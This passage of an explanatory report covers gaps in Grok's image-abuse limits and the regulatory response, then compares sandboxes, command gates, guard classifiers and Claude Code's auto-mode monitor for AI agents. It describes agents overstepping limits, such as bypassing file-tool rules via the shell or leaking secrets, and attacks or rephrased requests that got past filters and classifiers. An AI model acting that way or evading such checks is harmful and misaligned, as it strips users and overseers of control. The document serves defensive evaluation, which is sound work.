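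- **Where it may produce it.** In places where such images are illegal, X would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing. This block covered the Grok account and "Grok in X", which seems to mean the Grok tab. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X says it will sort of crack down* has the same interpretation.

After 9 January, subscribers could still obtain the images that had caused the outcry, because the first limit changed who could use the feature but not what it produced. The limit on what Grok may produce was much stronger, but according to the statement, it applied only to the Grok account. The regional block covered more ways of using Grok on X but applied in fewer countries. The descriptions of the three limits didn't mention the separate app and website.

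### What testers could still do

On 9 January, AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, found far fewer undressing images in the public feed, but paying users could still get them. Its lead researcher, Paul Bouchaud, told WIRED that the prompts and results were the same, "just fewer than before" (*X Didn't Fix Grok's 'Undressing' Problem*).

The day after the second announcement, Matthews (2026) reported in the Washington Times that free users could still change images with the edit button, so the subscriber limit didn't cover it. It's unclear whether the limit on revealing clothing covered the button, because Matthews didn't report trying to undress anyone in an image.

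The Verge tested the content limit and the regional block in the UK, and Grok refused some requests. According to TechSpot, The Verge's reporters could still undress real women in images on X's apps and websites with free accounts, often just by rephrasing the request. The block was therefore active but missed some requests, which is different from an edit button having no limit at all. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that the changes applied to public posts but not to the Grok assistant on X, and that users in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January.

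The separate website was more permissive than X. Bouchaud could use it to generate nudity that Grok on X would not produce, and to edit an uploaded photograph to show the person in a bikini. The table compares these findings with what X announced.

| Route | Limit on 9 January | Still possible on 9 January | Limit announced on 14 January | Still possible on 15 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public replies by the Grok account | Subscribers only | Sexualised edits for subscribers (WIRED) | Subscribers only; no edits of real people in revealing clothing; regional block | Unclear |
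| Edit button on X's website | None | Edits on free accounts (TechSpot) | Not named | Edits on free accounts (Matthews) |
| Long press in X's app | None | Edits on free accounts (TechSpot) | Not named | Sexualised edits of women in X's app in the UK (The Verge, via TechSpot) |
| Grok tab on X | None reported | Unclear | Regional block | Changes reportedly not applied (Taylor Wessing) |
| Separate Grok app and website | None | Free image generation (Bloomberg Law) | Not mentioned | Nudity and edits of uploaded photographs (Bouchaud, via Matthews) |

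Most of these tests were spot checks by a few people, so they don't give a failure rate. A refusal the next day may mean only that the filter had changed. The testers also used different accounts and requests, and they were in different countries. X and xAI have not published a technical description of the filters, so outsiders can't tell whether the routes had separate filters or one filter with different settings.

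The best measurements come from AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), but they cover only images made by the Grok account. In a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, about half showed people in minimal clothing. On 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. X announced the content limit only on 14 January, so the subscriber limit or an earlier, unannounced change to the filters probably caused much of the drop. The measurements don't show whether people had moved to the edit button or the separate app, which don't post their results as public replies.

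On 19 January, after the announcements, AI Forensics was still finding Grok Imagine images of people it suspected were minors, and it reported the images to the French authorities. In a later test, a reporter for The Verge uploaded photographs of himself, and Grok undressed him in the app, on X and on the separate website. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* suggests that the newer safeguards may have worked better for women. Since Grok undressed the reporter on all three routes, the weakness in this case seems to lie in what the filter recognised.

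### The companies' reasons and the critics' case

xAI limited image tools to subscribers to prevent anonymous abuse, according to Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. X has subscribers' card details, so it can in theory identify them more easily. Musk had also said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Both arguments treat the problem mainly as misconduct by users, to be dealt with after the image exists.

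The regional block follows from Musk's stated principle that Grok should obey each country's laws and refuse to produce anything illegal. He attributed unexpected results to "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which he said the company would fix as bugs. That may describe some of the rephrased requests in The Verge's test, but it doesn't explain the edit button, which free users could use normally.

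Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, argued that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that identifying offenders afterwards does not meaningfully limit the model. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs users had altered, said that many of the accounts targeting her already had paid verification. The British government complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

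Despite these strong objections, the first restriction had some value. Public replies put an altered image in front of a large audience, often beneath the victim's own post, and other image generators have no social network attached. Closing that route to most users could reduce humiliation and copying even while the same images remained available elsewhere. It offered less protection against determined users, who could make an image another way and then upload it to X.

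### The British investigation

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It examined whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content, including before making significant changes to its service, and whether X had removed such content quickly (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom called the measures of 14 January "a welcome development" but continued the investigation. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

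Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, although its investigation covers such images when they spread on X. It explained that the Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. An image a chatbot makes without searching the internet generally falls under the Act only if users can share it with others on the service or if it is pornographic. For a pornographic image in a private chat, the relevant duty is to keep children from seeing it.

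Other British rules depend less on how a user reaches Grok. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened an investigation into both X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. On 6 February, it also became a criminal offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

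By 14 October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, but it had not issued a provisional view. It had also found that, in certain circumstances, X showed pornography to accounts that had not passed the required age check. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content, complaints and reporting.

Ofcom's October update also states that xAI restricted the separate service in January to stop people from generating or viewing images of real people in revealing clothing. This seems to conflict with the tests by AI Forensics and The Verge. The restriction may have started later in the month, applied only in some countries or missed some requests. Ofcom gives no exact date and doesn't describe how it checked. *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, adds that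 Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the people shown had not consented.

SpaceXAI has since blocked people with British internet addresses from generating, viewing or sharing pornography with the image generator in the separate app or through links. It has also stopped its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom obtained these changes through discussions with the company, not a formal order. The changes brought the separate service closer to the limits on X, but only in the UK.

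### Indonesia, Malaysia and the European Union

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* reports that Indonesian ministers called sexual images made without consent a serious violation of human rights, and that both countries blocked access to Grok altogether. Such a block doesn't depend on the company's filters, but it also stops people from using the chatbot for harmless purposes.

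The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Like Ofcom's case, it concerns Grok as part of the social network. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) defines the subject as the deployment of "Grok's functionalities into X". The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks, and whether it submitted a special risk report before deploying functions that would critically affect those risks.

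The Commission can impose temporary measures if X doesn't make meaningful changes, according to HuffPost Greece's *Νέα έρευνα της Κομισιόν για το X και το Grok*. The investigation still had no outcome in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She examined the legal and technical links between X and the three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She argues that platforms' risk reports mean little if platforms can choose which connected services to include. Her full study is forthcoming, and the Commission has not ruled on the question.

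Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, whether or not the system is part of a social network. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against such images. Taylor Wessing, quoted by 444.hu, thinks the ban can also cover general image generators that lack proper protection if people can predictably obtain such content from them without substantial technical changes.

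This could bring the separate Grok app and website under the same requirement as Grok on X. A provider that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announces no action against Grok under the new rule. The Commission sent its first requests for information, under the Digital Services Act, to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, because people often find nudification apps through stores and search engines. The Commission is consulting until 8 January 2027 on guidelines for applying the ban.

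## How gaps are closed with fixed rules and with training

The EU's ban applies to what a system produces, whichever interface, mode or tool the user chooses. Developers can design a safeguard the same way by putting the check at a point that all of them share.

### Checks at the file or the network

On the command line, a sandbox can check every attempt to open a protected file, so the developer doesn't have to complete denylists like those that Chen and Lin tested. Rashidi describes the same approach for agents that use a web browser. A system called ceLLMate checks the requests the browser sends rather than individual clicks, because any change to a website has to reach the site's server as a request.

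Most coding agents offer a sandbox, but many users switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 77 reports, the agent could use the command line to get around limits on its built-in file tools. Another 41 involved a sandbox that was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or project builds, and the agent's software then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox. Users who kept seeing this offer sometimes disabled the sandbox altogether. Because the reports come from people who chose to post about a problem, the counts don't measure how common these problems are.

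To protect files that an agent is allowed to change, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for Linux that makes the agent's changes reversible. It has three main functions:

- **Staging.** YoloFS holds the agent's changes separately and leaves the original files as they were until the user accepts the changes.
- **Snapshots.** The agent can see which files each command changed, and return to an earlier state if a command did something unexpected.
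- **Progressive permission.** The user doesn't have to write a complete set of access rules in advance and can adjust them while the agent works.

Because these functions are part of the filesystem, they don't depend on recognising a command. The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but interrupted the user less with it.

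Staging can undo a deletion but not a leak. Leaks of secrets made up about 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks in the study, and only a check before the file is read can prevent them. Staging also relies on the user to review the changes at the end. People may do this more carefully than they answer permission prompts, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

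Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare sandboxes with access rules on the same tests. One reversible sandbox in his review intercepted every high-risk command and undid every change, but its developers ran that evaluation themselves. A company choosing between these approaches therefore has little independent evidence to compare them.

### One interpretation of each command

A developer can also close a gap by making sure that the software runs exactly what the gate approved. Li, whose *ParseGap* tests exposed disagreements between checkers and shells, designed a gate called ShellPlan to do this. It handles a command in four steps:

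1. **Parse the line once.** ShellPlan turns the text into a plan that lists each program, its arguments and any files that will receive its output. It supports only part of the shell's language and refers anything else to the user.
2. **Check the programs.** The policy must permit every program in the plan, including any nested inside another command. ShellPlan refers interpreters to the user, because they can run any code.
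3. **Check the arguments.** For 20 common utilities, ShellPlan has a list of permitted options and a limit on how many file names each may take. It refers any option that isn't on the list to the user.
4. **Run the plan.** ShellPlan starts the approved programs itself and never passes the original text to a shell. It fills in variables and wildcards at this point, then checks the completed arguments again before each program starts.

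Parsing the command once is not enough, because an allowed program's own options can make it do something forbidden. An earlier version without the argument lists permitted 32 of the 55 cases of this kind. The lists name what each program may do, so an option that Li overlooked triggers a prompt instead of being allowed.

Under a read-only policy, the finished version allowed none of Li's 4,174 attack cases. Li then tested ten models on nine attack tasks and ten ordinary ones, with no gate and with three different gates. The table shows the combined results.

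| Gate | Successful attacks, out of 90 | Ordinary tasks completed, out of 100 | Typical checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | None |
| Roo Code's checker | 56 | 84 | 2 milliseconds |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 87 | 6 seconds |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1 millisecond |

ShellPlan stopped every attack but blocked more legitimate work than any other gate tested. Nobody was available to approve commands in this test, so every command referred to the user was effectively refused. The six most capable models still completed 56 of their 60 ordinary tasks, compared with all 60 without a gate. The four smaller models fell from 33 of 40 to 18, probably because they were worse at rewriting rejected commands.

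Four of the ten ordinary tasks were designed to require shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the loss in normal use could be smaller. In recorded sessions of real programming work, ShellPlan accepted 75% of the read-only steps in one collection and none of the 108 in another, where every command began by changing directory. Two unsupported commands caused about 90% of these refusals, so a fairly small extension might recover much of the lost work.

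Li both built and tested ShellPlan, and its first two security audits found 14 flaws in total. Li fixed these, but a third audit found another weakness. Even without such flaws, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 4%, because the test included only 90 attacks, none of which succeeded.

ShellPlan also doesn't stop a permitted file viewer from printing the developer's password file, because preventing programs from reading secrets wasn't one of Li's design goals. ShellPlan's guarantee doesn't cover programs without an argument list either. When Li allowed a program that runs a project's tests, 44 of the 398 commands ShellPlan admitted broke the read-only policy, all by running that program.

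Even an improved command check covers only the commands sent through it. To try ShellPlan, one such check, in Codex, Li had to turn off the built-in shell, subagents, hooks and plugins, which could have run commands without it. ShellPlan then blocked all five read-only attacks that had worked against standard Codex.

### Training on several formats

Guard classifiers can have the same kind of gap as the models they protect. Developers train most of them on chat messages, and a classifier that recognises a harmful request may miss the same harm in a log of tool calls.

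Pham, Vu and colleagues (*UNIGUARD*, October 2026) tried to reduce this gap by training a classifier on the same cases in several formats. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented them as user requests, assistant answers, longer conversations, logs of one agent's actions and logs of several agents working together. A language model wrote the conversations and logs.

The training required the classifier to label each example as safe or unsafe. It also used *contrastive learning*, which trains a classifier to represent different versions of the same case similarly and different cases differently. Finally, it penalised the classifier for being more confident than its accuracy justified, because software may use that confidence to decide which cases to send to a person.

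The researchers scored the result with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are really unsafe, with *recall*, the share of unsafe cases that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for the classifier before and after this training, and for two larger classifiers built for particular tasks.

| Classifier | Agent logs (ATBench) | Policy violations (PolicyGuardBench) | User-defined policies (DynaBench) |
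|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| After UniGuard training | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG, built for agent logs | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard, built for policy violations | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |

Specialised classifiers such as PolicyGuard can fail badly outside their intended format. UniGuard was less accurate than each specialist on that specialist's main test but did reasonably well on all three. Its scores on ordinary requests and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average. When Pham and colleagues left out contrastive learning, the average score on the three tests in the table fell by 20.5 points, so the extra formats alone don't explain the improvement.

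These results are promising, but with a score of 66.4, the classifier would miss about a third of the unsafe agent logs if its precision and recall were equal. The test formats were also not completely new, because the training data included agent logs with a different layout. Pham and colleagues don't claim that the method works for new tools or subjects, and they didn't test speech or images.

UniGuard trains the classifier that checks an agent, not the model that chooses the actions. Nawal and colleagues' experiment with written refusals is more relevant to the model itself. It reduced harmful tool calls with little loss of legitimate tool use in only three of seven models. Anyone who trains a model to refuse tool calls therefore needs to measure both harmful and legitimate calls, because a model that stops using its tools will appear safe if only harmful calls are counted.

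### A model that reviews each action

Anthropic built auto mode for Claude Code because users were approving 93% of permission prompts, a figure it put at 97% by August 2026. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips all prompts. Without an automatic reviewer, many users would therefore have had very little review of Claude Code's actions.

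Auto mode immediately allows most file reads and edits inside the project, as well as actions that the user's narrow allow rules cover. The classifier reviews the rest, such as most shell commands, web requests, external tools and the creation of subagents.

The review has up to two stages. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic published the error rates for both stages in March 2026:

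| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far but passed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks that passed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents most unnecessary interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

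When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. This makes a mistaken block less disruptive, but it also gives the agent a chance to find an unchecked route. Auto mode therefore stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and hands control back to the user, or ends the session if nobody is present.

Subagents need an extra check because their tasks come from the main agent but look like user requests to a classifier that watches only the subagent. Auto mode reviews the task before the main agent hands it over and reviews the subagent's actions again when the subagent returns its results.

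Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research company paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 prompts. They may have been less cautious than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the difference is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

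A separate test of prompt injection provides little evidence that the classifier prevents such attacks, because the models resisted nearly all of them without it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Without any permission checks, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%.

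Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Blocked calls and continued attempts

The GAP benchmark, which compares written refusals with tool calls, also tests fixed rules. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each scenario without rules, with rules that only recorded violations, and with rules that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results.

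Enforcement made all six models less likely to attempt a forbidden call and then reveal personal data in an answer. With the neutral system prompt, the share of runs in which this happened fell by 6 percentage points for Claude, the smallest drop, and by 31 for GLM-4.7, the largest. The experiment can't separate the effect of blocking calls from the effect of removing personal data.

The rules didn't measurably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. The design also made a reduction unlikely, because a model didn't learn that the rules were active until they blocked a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. The result therefore doesn't show whether a block discourages further attempts in the same session.

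Developers shouldn't expect a rule on one route to make the model more careful on others. If they add a tool and forget to write a rule for it, the model may attempt forbidden calls there as often as it would have without rules on the other routes.

The rules also flagged 3.8% of the runs in which the user asked for something legitimate. The rate was zero for Claude and 14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. In one flagged run, DeepSeek had to check a single setting but then requested the entire configuration. Blocking that request would arguably have been correct, so the figure may overstate how much legitimate work the rules would prevent.

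### Choosing between rules and learned refusals

The table compares the two approaches on the points that matter most for coverage gaps.

| Point of comparison | Fixed rules | Learned refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Routes nobody anticipated | A rule for one tool doesn't cover another, but a limit on a file or network address can cover new programs | Carry over partly, to an extent that depends on the model |
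| Predictability | The same action gets the same decision until someone changes the software or settings | Decisions vary with wording, format and chance |
| Sensitivity to context | Low, because a file path or command rarely shows the user's purpose | High, but a persuasive user or planted text can mislead the model |
| Legitimate work lost | 3.8% of legitimate runs flagged in GAP; about a fifth of otherwise completed tasks lost with ShellPlan | Little in some models, but training can make others avoid their tools |
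| Ease of audit | People can read the rules, though they may miss a route | People can only test samples of behaviour |

Relying mainly on fixed rules makes the most sense when a developer can name exactly what needs protection, such as a file, a web address or a spending limit. A rule enforced at that point still works if an attacker fools the model or the company switches models. Rashidi reports that the Open Agent Passport, a system for checking tool calls, cut the success rate of attacks from 74.6% to zero under a strict policy. Rules can also take some account of context. PORTICO, another system in his review, gives an agent permission for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part is finished.

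Learned refusals are more useful than fixed rules when the harm depends on meaning, because a rule can't easily determine whether medical advice is dangerous or whether a user has agreed to an action. They also stay with the model when another company uses it through an API without adding rules. But neither learned refusals nor guard classifiers can guarantee that a given file will stay private.

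Most agents need both fixed rules and training. For the password file, the developer can use a deny rule for the built-in tools and a sandbox for the command line, and rely on the model or a classifier for actions that no rule covers. Anthropic recommends a similar combination for limiting which websites Claude Code can contact. The developer blocks command-line programs that fetch web pages with a deny rule, lets the built-in fetching tool use only approved sites, and adds a network limit in the sandbox in case a command gets past the deny rule.

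For a combination of checks to work, approval from one must not switch off another, as happens when an allow rule in Codex disables the sandbox. Auto mode applies the user's deny rules before the classifier makes any decision, so the classifier can't approve what those rules forbid.

The checks must also catch different mistakes. In Anthropic's study, people rejected only six dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. A sandbox is likely to add more than a second reviewer, because it limits what a command can do even if every reviewer misjudges it.

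### A test for every route

A gap can reopen whenever a product gains a new tool or mode, so someone has to keep testing the product. The test should check whether the setting prevented what it was meant to prevent, not just whether the model refused. For the password file, a tester can replace the real passwords with a random string and check whether that string ever reaches the model or leaves the computer. This detects a successful read even if the model replies with a refusal.

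The tester next lists every way the agent might reach the file, including different tools and different ways of starting the agent. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that a main agent in auto mode overrides a subagent's own permission mode, and that a resumed session doesn't always restore its earlier mode. A test in a new, ordinary session would miss both.

| Route to the dummy secret | What the tester needs to confirm |
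|---|---|
| Built-in tools for reading and searching files | The deny rule covers each tool |
| A shell command or a script | The sandbox is running and blocks access to the file |
| An external tool | The tool has no access to the file through its own permissions |
| A subagent | The main agent's restrictions still apply |
| An unattended or resumed session | The session starts with the intended rules and sandbox |
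| A changed copy of the project, such as one with a link to the file | The check follows the link to the real file |

The tester then runs the same test on every route, along with controls, like those in Li's trials, that the software should clearly allow or block. The controls matter because an agent that has stopped working will never leak a secret, and a disabled gate may look safe if the model happens to refuse.

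One run is often enough to find a missing fixed rule, but learned refusals need many runs because they sometimes fail by chance. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit for the failure rate:

p ≈ 3 / n

A route with no failures in 30 runs could still fail up to about 10% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure on each route. The results for each route should be kept separate.

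After a repair, testers need new cases as well as the ones that exposed the problem. Apollo Research, a safety company, gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had got past auto mode and kept another set private. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the private attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Retesting only the original failures would have shown the improvement but not the new misses.

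All the tests should run again after any change to the model, the agent's software, its default mode or its settings, and after anyone connects a new tool. A new tool also needs its own row in the list, because the existing tests can't detect a gap on a route they don't use. When a maker extends a setting to another product, as GitHub did with Copilot's file exclusions, the administrator should test that product before relying on the announcement.
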